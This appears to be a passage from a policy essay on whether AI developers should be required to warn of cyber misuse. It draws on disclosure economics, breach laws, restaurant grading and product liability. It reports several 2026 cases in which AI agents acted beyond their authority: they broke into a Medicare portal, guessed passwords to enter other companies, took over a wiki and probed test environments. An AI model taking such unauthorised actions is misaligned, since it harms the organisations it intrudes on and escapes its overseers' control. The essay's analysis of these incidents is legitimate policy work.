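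## What mandates bring out and what they suppress

Supporters of compulsory warnings argue that, without a mandate, developers gain less from a warning than the public does, put themselves at a disadvantage to silent competitors when they are candid, and publish reports that nobody can compare because each developer chooses its own format. These claims are largely right, but they are not enough to justify a law.

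### The case for a mandate and its weak points

A developer weighs a warning by its own costs and benefits. Suppose the warning would cost it 5 in lost sales and legal risk, bring it 3 in goodwill, and save hospitals and other targets 50. Society would gain 48 overall, but the developer would lose 2, so it would stay silent. An expected penalty above 2 for silence would make warning the better choice for the developer. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations told the leaders of the US Senate that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to write those standards.

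The same reasoning can lead developers to issue too many warnings. If a developer loses 5 by exaggerating a threat but gains 8 in publicity, it comes out 3 ahead, even when defenders waste 20 on needless precautions. A duty to disclose doesn't discourage such exaggeration. It also requires legislators to describe in advance the warnings that developers would otherwise withhold. They can easily miss some, as they did in the American state laws, which leave out most cyber misuse.

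Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that admits its internal models work with little human oversight. That developer may attract regulators' attention, while a rival that does the same but reports nothing attracts none. A mandate requires both to report, but only what they know. A rival that never examined how its models behave still has nothing to report, so the advantage that silent firms have under voluntary reporting may simply pass to firms that don't investigate.

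Common rules make reports comparable only if they specify what to measure. The EU Code asks for a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", which one developer could answer in a paragraph and another in fifty pages. Naming particular tests would solve that problem only temporarily, because tests stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report scores on two well-known programming and research benchmarks, but note that the most capable models may be getting close to the maximum on both. If a statute named those benchmarks, developers would soon report nearly identical scores.

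### How a duty to disclose can reward ignorance

The objection about firms that don't look is an old one in economics. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller's willingness to test its product depends "in a paradoxical way" on the law. In its model, the seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

A worked example shows why. A product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 40 if it is dangerous. Both are equally likely, and nobody knows which it is until the firm pays 10 for a test. Buyers cannot see whether the firm has tested.

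When a law requires firms to disclose any test results they have, buyers assume that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they pay the average value, 70. A firm that tests will sell for 100 half the time and 40 the other half, which also averages 70, but it has spent 10 on the test, so it does better by not testing.

Without the law, if buyers expect firms to test, they conclude that a silent firm has found a danger, so they pay only 40.

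| | Firm tests | Firm does not test |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires disclosure | ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 − 10 = 60 | 70 |
| Disclosure is voluntary | ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 − 10 = 60 | 40 |

Firms could not settle into skipping tests under the voluntary rule either. If buyers believed that nobody tested, they would pay 70 for a silent firm's product. A firm could then test in secret, sell for 100 if the result was good, and hide a bad result and still sell for 70. Because it could hide a bad result, the firm would average 85, or 75 after paying for the test, which is more than the 70 it would get without testing.

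The voluntary rule isn't necessarily better. In this example the test costs 10 and affects only the price, since buyers take the product whatever the result. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information of this kind. He concluded that sellers should have to disclose, and that only buyers may need the right to keep quiet. His paper therefore supports only half of the objection. But a later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that a mandatory rule no longer gives the ideal outcome if sellers know more than buyers even before they investigate. Frontier developers are in that position, because they have watched a model train before they run any formal test.

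The test becomes worth its cost when somebody can act on the result. Suppose a dangerous product would hurt outsiders, and a warning would let them avoid losses of 40. If the product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, testing saves them 20 on average, twice what the test costs. The firm ignores that saving, so it still does not test under the disclosure duty, and the outsiders get no warning.

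### Why the objection is weaker for warnings

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyzed the general case, in which firms face different testing costs. They found that firms always learn more about their products' risks under voluntary disclosure. A firm that tests can hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test is judged too harshly because buyers can't distinguish it from firms hiding bad results. Either rule can be better for society, depending on the values in the model.

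We can adapt the example to show what is at stake. Take 100 firms, of which half can test for 10 and the rest cannot afford to test at all. Under voluntary disclosure, the 50 that can test do so. On average 25 of them find that their product is safe and say so. The other 25 find a danger and hide among the 50 untested firms, and buyers pay all 75 silent firms the same:

(50 × 70 + 25 × 40) / 75 = 60

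A buyer who unknowingly gets a dangerous product pays 60 for something worth 40.

| Rule for the 50 firms that can test | Announce that they are safe | Announce a danger | Know of a danger and hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Duty to disclose results | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to test and disclose results | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure can be better for society than mandatory disclosure only because consumers hear more often about products that are safe. A cyber-misuse warning is bad news about safety, so it is not among the extra information that voluntary disclosure brings out. Neither a voluntary rule nor a bare duty to disclose produces such warnings.

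The voluntary rule still has one advantage that the model leaves out. A developer that finds a danger and says nothing can still fix it by strengthening its safeguards or delaying a release, which a developer that never looked would not know to do. Anyone who wants to prevent attacks, not only inform the public, should therefore prefer those 25 silent but informed firms to 25 ignorant ones.

A disclosure duty is also unlikely to stop developers from measuring what their models can do. Customers pay for models that are good at programming and finding flaws, so developers would run many of these tests anyway and advertise the scores. The duty is more likely to discourage work that can only produce bad news, such as searching old logs for misuse or looking for ways around the developer's own safeguards. Anthropic discovered its models' three break-ins through a search of this kind. If a law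 had punished companies for what they found but not for failing to search, Anthropic's lawyers would have had a reason to advise against searching.

Strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product does whether or not it was careless, could remove much of the problem. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because buyers know they will be compensated and stop caring about the risk. If buyers can also take precautions, the firm has a reason to reveal even bad news so that they protect themselves. A developer that had to pay for every attack committed with its model would likewise want hospitals to be ready. But few victims can prove which model an attacker used, and the problem returns under the more common rule of negligence, which makes only careless firms pay.

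### What a duty to test has to specify

A law can close the gap by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. In the first example, the firm then nets 60, the same as under the voluntary rule, and the public hears the bad results as well as the good. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly control how much firms tested, it should make them disclose the results.

This argument assumes that the test works perfectly. Suppose the law requires only that the firm run a test, and the firm finds one that costs 1 and never detects anything. It can truthfully report that it found no danger. Buyers learn nothing from this, so they still pay 70, and the firm nets 69 instead of the 60 it would have made with an honest test.

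Arnold and Llerena give the same advice from the legal side. If a company must report only the results of a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. California's rule on internal use comes close to this. A developer can't quietly abandon its assessments, because its safety framework is enforceable, but it writes the framework itself and can promise little in it. Arnold and Llerena also want reports at regular intervals, partly because a deadline tied to a product launch gives companies a reason to rush the assessment.

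When regulators require specific tests, they tend to define them narrowly. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous. An AI law might similarly require a test on a simulated network with no defenders, but not a test of attacks that begin with a stolen password.

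Leaving the choice to firms can also make warnings less informative. *Test Design*, an economic study of certification, finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve the information by raising the standard for passing. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework have a similar form, so a declaration that a model has reached High gives little information about how far it exceeds the threshold.

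### What disclosure rules have done in other fields

Other industries have had disclosure rules for decades. Four of them are relevant to AI warnings, though they differ in who discovers a problem and who can act on it.

| Field | What people report | Who discovers it | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Theft of personal data, to the people affected | The company | A report of observed misuse, sent to known victims |
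| Restaurants | A hygiene grade, to passers-by | A public inspector | An independent test of a released model |
| Listed companies | A serious cyber incident, to investors | The company | An incident report |
| Aviation | Mistakes and near misses, in confidence | Pilots, controllers and mechanics | A report of something that nearly went wrong |

None of the four closely resembles a forecast about future models or a declaration that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold, so the evidence is more relevant to reports of incidents and misuse than to early warning.

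### Breach notification and identity theft

By the end of 2009, 45 American states had laws requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The states had acted in different years, which let researchers compare them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) collected counts of the identity thefts that consumers in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission in every half-year from 2002 to 2009. They measured how those counts changed when a state adopted a law, after allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

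Breach notification laws were expected to reduce identity theft in two ways. People who received a notice could close accounts or freeze their credit, and companies would spend more on security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices. One version of the study estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 5.7% on average.

That figure differs between versions of the study. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported a fall of only 2% from an early version with data ending in 2007 (Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*), while Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) gives 6.1%. All three versions show a small fall. One reason it is small is that the laws can affect only thefts that begin with a company's data. In one telephone survey, 12% of victims traced the theft to their dealings with a company and 56% did not know how it had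 happened. The figures also depend on victims reporting the crime. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still described the effectiveness of these laws as "far from settled".

Romanosky and colleagues did not use the number of reported breaches as their measure, because the laws made companies reveal breaches they would once have hidden. Anyone judging an AI reporting law will face the same problem. Reports of misuse should rise after the law takes effect, but that rise will be weak evidence that misuse has become more common.

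State breach notification laws also vary. At least 25 states required a notice when an outsider had probably obtained the data, while others required one only if harm to consumers was likely. Maximum penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects that scholars have treated these laws as if they all did the same thing, and proposes to identify which versions work by looking at details such as who enforces them and whether regulators also receive a report. The American AI laws have mostly adopted the harm-based trigger, with the threshold set at catastrophic harm.

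The legal scholar Fred Cate argues against breach notices. If a breach does real harm, he says, a letter does too little and shifts the burden to the victim, and if it does not, the letter is a needless expense. He also worries that people who get too many notices will stop reading them. But a notice can help even when a breach is harmful, because someone who freezes their credit after receiving one avoids harm that the company could no longer prevent. Cate's criticism does apply to a general warning about AI sent to a small hospital with no security staff. A developer's report of misuse would work like a good breach notice if it reached the organisations that the attackers had targeted and described what to look for.

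### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving every restaurant a hygiene grade card after each inspection. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others left display voluntary for months. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare mandatory and voluntary display. For *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

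| Effect of the grade cards | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score, out of 100 | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |

Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene, although inspectors had been recording scores for years. Once customers could see the grades, cleaner restaurants earned more. The difference in hygiene scores between compulsory and voluntary display was small, about one point, and in one version of the analysis it was not statistically significant. Jin and Leslie warn against treating this as evidence for voluntary disclosure, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have cleaned up in the expectation that display would soon become compulsory, as it did in most places.

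A voluntary scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, worked less well. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with poor results posted less often, but so did some of the best. Bederson and colleagues suspect that the best restaurants were showing they had no need to boast. If so, a missing grade is hard to interpret, because it could mean either a poor result or an excellent one.

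Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, the most famous result from Los Angeles, but it has not held up well. Officials in many cities cited the figure when they adopted grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to 1983–2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades arrived, so admissions were already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had never introduced grades, they found the same apparent effect. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the fall relative to central and northern California but conceded that it was insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggest that the policy may have influenced neighbouring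 counties too. That is possible, but the same argument would explain away almost any failure to find a difference. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue.

Higher scores can also result from more lenient inspections. According to the Transparency Policy Project, researchers found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A developer that grades its own models has a much stronger motive to be lenient than a county inspector does.

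The most important feature of the Los Angeles scheme for AI is that the county did the inspecting. No restaurant could avoid a bad grade by declining to find out how dirty its kitchen was, so requiring restaurants to display their grades could not discourage testing. With inspections guaranteed, compulsory and voluntary display had fairly similar effects. This suggests that lawmakers regulating frontier models should first decide who does the testing, and only then who publishes the results.

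### Listed companies that say too much or too little

The SEC's rule on material cyber incidents took effect in December 2023, and companies soon began reporting incidents under it that were not material. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each used the section of the form meant for material incidents to report that Russian state hackers had broken into employees' email, while stating that the attack had not materially affected their operations. Companies had good reason to err on the side of caution, since they face no penalty for using the more serious section. In May 2024, the SEC official responsible for company filings asked firms to use a different section when they had not judged an incident material, so that investors could tell the two kinds apart.

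Companies can also comply while telling readers very little. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies between $990,000 and $4 million for playing down intrusions in earlier filings. One of them, Unisys, had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew that hackers had taken gigabytes of data in two intrusions. These cases arose under older rules, and they show why a regulator needs the power to check a report against what the company knew. An AI developer could be similarly vague, writing that people "may" misuse its model after its own staff had seen them do so.

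In November 2023, before the SEC's disclosure rule was in force, a ransomware gang complained to the agency that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. Under a similar rule for AI developers, a gang that had tricked a model into helping it could put the same kind of pressure on the developer.

Penalties for hiding bad news may also discourage firms from publishing good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find this effect in a theoretical model where firms risk lawsuits for concealing unfavourable information. The title suggests the reason, which is that silence becomes reassuring once the law punishes firms for concealing trouble. They still conclude that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information out, especially where disclosure would reveal business secrets, of which frontier developers have many.

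Under the SEC's rule, as under the state AI laws, the company decides whether an event is serious enough to report. But the SEC's rule is meant to inform investors, who want to know what an attack will cost the company, whereas a possible victim of cyber misuse wants to know how the attack worked.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the news never reached TWA.

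The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a system for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report mistakes in confidence. NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the system since 1976. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. It has received more than two million reports.

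Aviation's system for reporting near misses is voluntary and offers protection in return for reports, so it is a precedent for a safe harbour more than for a mandate. Airlines must separately notify the authorities of accidents, which are hard to hide anyway, whereas only the people involved may know about a near miss. The voluntary system brings in a great deal of information but no reliable statistics, because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

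Something like the United crew's escape could happen in AI. A developer may catch a model probing the limits of its test environment, fix the problem and tell nobody, while a rival's model is about to do the same. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies submit anonymised and combined reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem.

An aviation-style reporting scheme would give AI developers much less anonymity than it gives pilots and mechanics. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft, but fewer than a dozen companies build frontier models, so a report about a model with unusual hacking skills would practically identify its developer. Pilots also share the danger they report, while a developer's worst mistakes may harm strangers. Immunity for a tired pilot does the public little harm, but immunity for a company whose model has damaged a hospital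 would take away the hospital's best chance of compensation. Protecting developers who report promptly from regulatory fines, while leaving victims free to sue, would keep the useful part of the aviation scheme with less harm to the public.

### Rules that arrive late

Mandates take time to write. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it left the details to CISA. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. By comparison, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in the company's safety framework in about seven months.

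California moved faster with SB 53 because it put the definitions in the statute, but they are now hard to change. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to adjust what developers must report, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine the next. Agencies can also be slow to act, however, as CISA's experience shows. A sensible compromise is for the statute to impose a basic duty that applies immediately and for the agency to refine the list of events later. Developers would then still have to follow the original rule if the agency were slow to update it.

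### Compelled speech

A developer could also challenge an American mandate in court, because the First Amendment protects a right not to speak. However, in *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services in advertising, provided the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. In a 2018 case about notices California required in pregnancy centres, it made clear that this leniency does not extend to every statement a state wants an organisation to make.

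A more recent case is closer to AI. A California law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material, and to show them to the state on request. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an order blocking that requirement. The reports would have stayed confidential, but the court still objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer could argue that a compulsory assessment of catastrophic risk is equally a matter of opinion.

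The state can reasonably reply that the children's law asked companies to judge the effects of what other people say online, whereas a cyber assessment concerns what a product can do to a computer. Still, the objection is stronger against some duties than others. It has less force against a duty to report facts, such as a score on a named test, the number of accounts banned for hacking, or the date an intrusion began, than against a duty to state whether a model is "dangerous" or estimate how likely criminals are to use it, which are judgements that experts dispute. Legislators worried about the courts would therefore do best to ask for measurements, which outsiders also need to compare developers.

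### The first year of the AI laws

SB 53 had been in force for almost a year by December 2026, but its incident reports were confidential and the first public summary was not due until 2027. Unless a developer publishes its own report, nobody outside government can say how many reports the state has received or whether any were useful. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws limit what officials can share about internal use, even though the federal government is usually better placed to act on that information.

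Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models before the law took effect, so the existence of these documents is weak evidence of what disclosure the law has prompted. The European Commission had gained the power to impose fines only four months earlier.

Some of the year's most informative documents were voluntary, including OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach and its early notice about Astra. After both were published, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories, who were lobbying for stricter rules, complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. That charge is too sweeping, since OpenAI had described Astra's abilities in some detail before its release. But they were right that the public learned of those abilities because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

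The laws may explain some of that openness, so it should not all be credited to goodwill. Los Angeles restaurants cleaned their kitchens even in cities that did not yet require them to display grades, possibly because they expected the requirement to come. In 2026, frontier developers were subject to one state law, two more were about to take effect, and Congress was debating a federal one. Developers may have disclosed some information voluntarily to shape those rules or prepare for them. Finding out how much would require a year with no mandate in prospect.

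## Whether a developer should wait to be required

As of December 2026, United States law leaves most warnings of cyber misuse to the developer's own judgement. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can warn people voluntarily or wait until a legislature requires it and its rivals to do so. Whether such a requirement would be good policy is a separate question. Both supporters and opponents of a mandate could think that a firm should warn people without one, or that it should keep quiet.

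### The duty to warn

The argument for speaking has four premises:

1. The developer knows of a serious danger to other people.
2. Those people can reduce the danger if the developer tells them.
3. Telling them costs less than the harm it would avoid.
4. Telling them does not itself add more danger than it removes.

The developer should therefore warn the people at risk, even if the law doesn't require it. This conclusion also depends on the moral principle that anyone who can prevent serious harm to others by making a smaller sacrifice ought to do so. A developer owes more to the people its model endangers than a passer-by owes to strangers, because it built the model and earns money from it. The principle can therefore apply to the developer even if, as many philosophers think, it is too demanding for a passer-by who would have to make a large sacrifice.

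Before release, a developer often suspects a danger without being sure of it, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex. A warning is less valuable when the danger is uncertain, but it is still useful, which weakens the argument that a duty to warn begins only when the facts are clear. For example, a warning with a 5% chance of preventing a $10 million loss has an expected value of $500,000. The developer can also state how unsure it is.

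On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Nobody had told it to break in, so this was an unauthorised act by a model and not cyber misuse. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to "understand more of the facts" first, but now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information".

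Ji and Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that finding flaws and writing patches is only part of the work. Someone also has to install the patches on essential systems that are fragile, understaffed and cannot be shut down. A warning does little for an organisation that cannot install them.

The Medicare case shows that the choice of recipient matters too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the agency took the portal offline that evening. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

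A general warning is harder to act on than a specific one. Services Australia could close one portal, but a hospital that hears of a dangerous new model has to guess which of its systems are at risk. The duty to warn is therefore stronger when the developer knows who is in danger and from what.

A warning can be very expensive for the developer, but not every loss is a reason against giving one. If customers leave because the model is riskier than they had believed, the developer loses only sales that depended on their ignorance. Overreaction by officials and lawsuits without merit are valid concerns, but a public announcement is much more likely to provoke either than a private message to the owner of a vulnerable system.

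Finding incidents can cost a developer more than reporting them. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. The duty-to-warn argument applies only to what a developer already knows, so it does not support a duty to search. That duty needs a further premise, that a firm which releases or tests dangerous models ought to look for the harm they do.

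A warning can also help attackers, but the developer controls how much detail it gives and to whom. The risk that an announcement will encourage rivals to build the same capability is harder to judge. That risk may have been a reason for keeping quiet when few companies could build such models, but by late 2026 every large developer was already trying to build them.

The argument therefore most strongly supports private notice to the people the developer can identify and to officials who can reach the rest. It also supports a public warning when too many people are at risk to contact, or when officials do not pass the message on.

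### What product-liability law already expects

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem, in which a manufacturer discovers a danger after selling a product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarised the law on defective products in 1998. Under Section 10 of that summary, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quotes it, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn "if a reasonable person in the seller's position would provide such a warning".

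Under the same section, a reasonable seller would warn if four conditions hold. First, the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk. Second, it can identify the people to warn and assume that they are unaware of the risk. Third, it can reach them, and they can act on the warning. Fourth, the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions are close to the premises of the moral argument, but "should know" makes the legal duty broader by covering a seller that would have found the danger if it had looked. The duty is narrower in another respect, because the seller must be able to identify the people at risk. That requirement fits the owner of a portal that a model has broken into much better than it fits every hospital in the country.

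Reed Smith (1998), a law firm, explains that manufacturers must warn not only customers but also other people who they should know could reduce the risk, though not about risks that are obvious or generally known. A developer could argue that everyone now knows AI models help hackers. That might excuse it from repeating the general point, but would hardly excuse failing to warn that a particular model can take over a company's network unaided.

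According to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's Supreme Court has held that what a manufacturer learns after a sale can oblige it to notify buyers. Manufacturers dislike this duty. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes the two professors who drafted the 1998 summary calling it a "monster duty" and "timeless". One reason is that claims can arise decades after a sale. In a 1999 Pennsylvania appeal, Judge Lally-Green considered a claim that the maker of a refrigeration system built in 1964 had failed to tell its owner about a newly recommended part some time between 1985 and 1993. A frontier developer has an easier task, since it can withdraw an old model or change its safeguards for every user at once.

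It is unsettled how far any of this applies to AI, because courts have not agreed on whether a model is a product, and a criminal's decision to misuse it comes between the developer and the victim. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers may owe a duty of care to members of the public who use or interact with their models. It predicts that developers will argue that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation, and proposes allowing that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that a developer could not escape liability because its own safeguards were weak. It is less clear that the duty would extend to a victim, such as a hospital, that has never interacted with the model.

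Still, the uncertainty is a problem for a developer that plans to wait until the law requires a warning. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes liability for harm as America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI. Even if no statute requires a given warning, a jury may decide after an attack that the developer owed one.

### How late developers disclosed breaches in 2026

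In the summer of 2026, four developers had to decide what to do about intrusions by their own models. As in the Medicare breach, the models acted without authorisation during tests or internal work, and no person was misusing them. The cases are therefore evidence only about how quickly firms disclose hacking that outsiders cannot see.

| Developer | Breach | Developer learned of it | Those affected heard | The public heard |
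|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google | May | End of July | Google says it made sure they knew, but gives no date | 18 September, after a newspaper report |
| Meta | Date not published | From its testing contractor, date not published | Not stated | 5 August, the day of a press report |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |

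Anthropic was the quickest to disclose once it knew. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into one of three real organisations. Anthropic told the public six days later. The two organisations it reached at first had not noticed anything. But Anthropic had held the records of the April breach for about three months, and it searched them only after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach.

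OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach and then at least 29 more to report it. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the reporting delay. Finding the breach sooner would have required a duty to monitor.

Google's case is the most instructive on waiting for a legal requirement, because the company defended its silence. At the end of July, Irregular, the security firm running the test, told Google that the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. It had guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found online in the other two. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because the model had done no damage. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, and told reporters that it had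 notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards hackers for finding its flaws. The comparison is weak, since a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to attack it. Jack Cable, the chief executive of the security company Corridor, objected that the models were "doing actual cyberattacks". In Google's defence, it says the three companies were told, and they had the strongest claim to a warning. Anthropic had also already published the fault in Irregular's test environment, so other developers knew what to check. But for seven weeks the public lacked a fact about Gemini that it needed to judge Google.

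It is impossible to tell what Meta would have done had the press not reported the breach, because its statement came on the same day that The Information, a technology news outlet, published the story from its own sources, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular had told Meta of the breach and that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

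In another OpenAI case, Reuters reported in September that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, which carries the Reuters account, adds that the company admitted some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software. The EU Code would not clearly have required OpenAI to report the wiki takeover. Its deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the takeover did not fit cleanly into either category. A developer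 that reports only what the law requires could therefore leave such incidents undisclosed.

Developers may behave differently when people misuse their models. They have a criminal to blame, which makes disclosure less embarrassing, but the police may ask them to delay it. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the Chinese espionage campaign, compared with six days in July. The same managers still decide whether to disclose, and they know that few outsiders could contradict them. The table also cannot include breaches that firms have kept secret, so the true record may be worse.

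A developer's disclosure habits can change quickly under criticism. When an OpenAI agent hacked a New South Wales government system shortly before the October hearing, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring. On 16 September, OpenAI had also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for disclosing unintended behavior by its models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that staff report such cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI published six cases that day, but Australians had still not heard about the Medicare incident, six days after the company's email.

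### The case for waiting

A developer might have selfish reasons to wait, but one that wants to protect the public could also think it should hold back warnings until a rule binds every developer.

The first argument for waiting is that a firm that speaks while others are silent may suffer for it, as in the game between two developers. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their breaches, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both stop developing their technology, and a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about Hugging Face. Google had similar news but avoided such a reaction for seven weeks. If these reactions weaken careful firms, careless ones will gain market share and more influence over what comes next.

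But silence often only postpones the harm to a developer, and may increase it. Suppose that telling people now would do a developer 5 units of harm, and that having its silence exposed later would do 20. Silence then does less expected harm only if the chance of exposure is below one in four. Google had to answer for both the breaches and its silence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that the company's apology was largely about how it had handled the breach. A prompt call in August would not have prevented all of this, but OpenAI would have had much less to apologise for.

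This calculation gives a developer little reason to warn when exposure is very unlikely, which is when a warning matters most. Services Australia might never have found the breach. OpenAI told it anyway, late and through a public inbox, so narrow self-interest does not explain everything developers do. By September, though, reporters and former employees were looking closely at the company, and it may have thought the breach would become public.

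The fear of lawsuits is reasonable, but it is a weaker reason to stay silent than it seems. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts already accept a company's safety reports and risk analyses, both internal and published, as evidence of what it knew or could foresee. Once a victim sues, the developer may have to hand over its test results even if it never mentioned them. Silence mainly makes the victim less likely to find out there is anyone to sue. That protects the developer at the victim's expense, and a jury that later sees the documents will also see that the developer gave no warning.

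A more principled reason for waiting is that companies should not decide matters of national security. Elly Rostoum wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Anthropic was "behaving like a regulator" when it restricted Mythos, since it set the terms of disclosure and access itself. Just Security objects to relying on a company's goodwill for the same reason. Ji and Lohn add that the federal government has traditionally collected intelligence on cyber threats and issued guidance about them, and that companies have more incentive to limit their own liability than to protect the country. On this view, an executive who announces a dangerous model may alarm allies or alert enemies without a mandate from voters.

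These are good reasons for giving officials a say, but not for telling nobody. An executive who stays silent has also made a decision about national security, and officials cannot correct that decision if they don't know about it. A developer that takes the objection seriously should therefore go to the government early.

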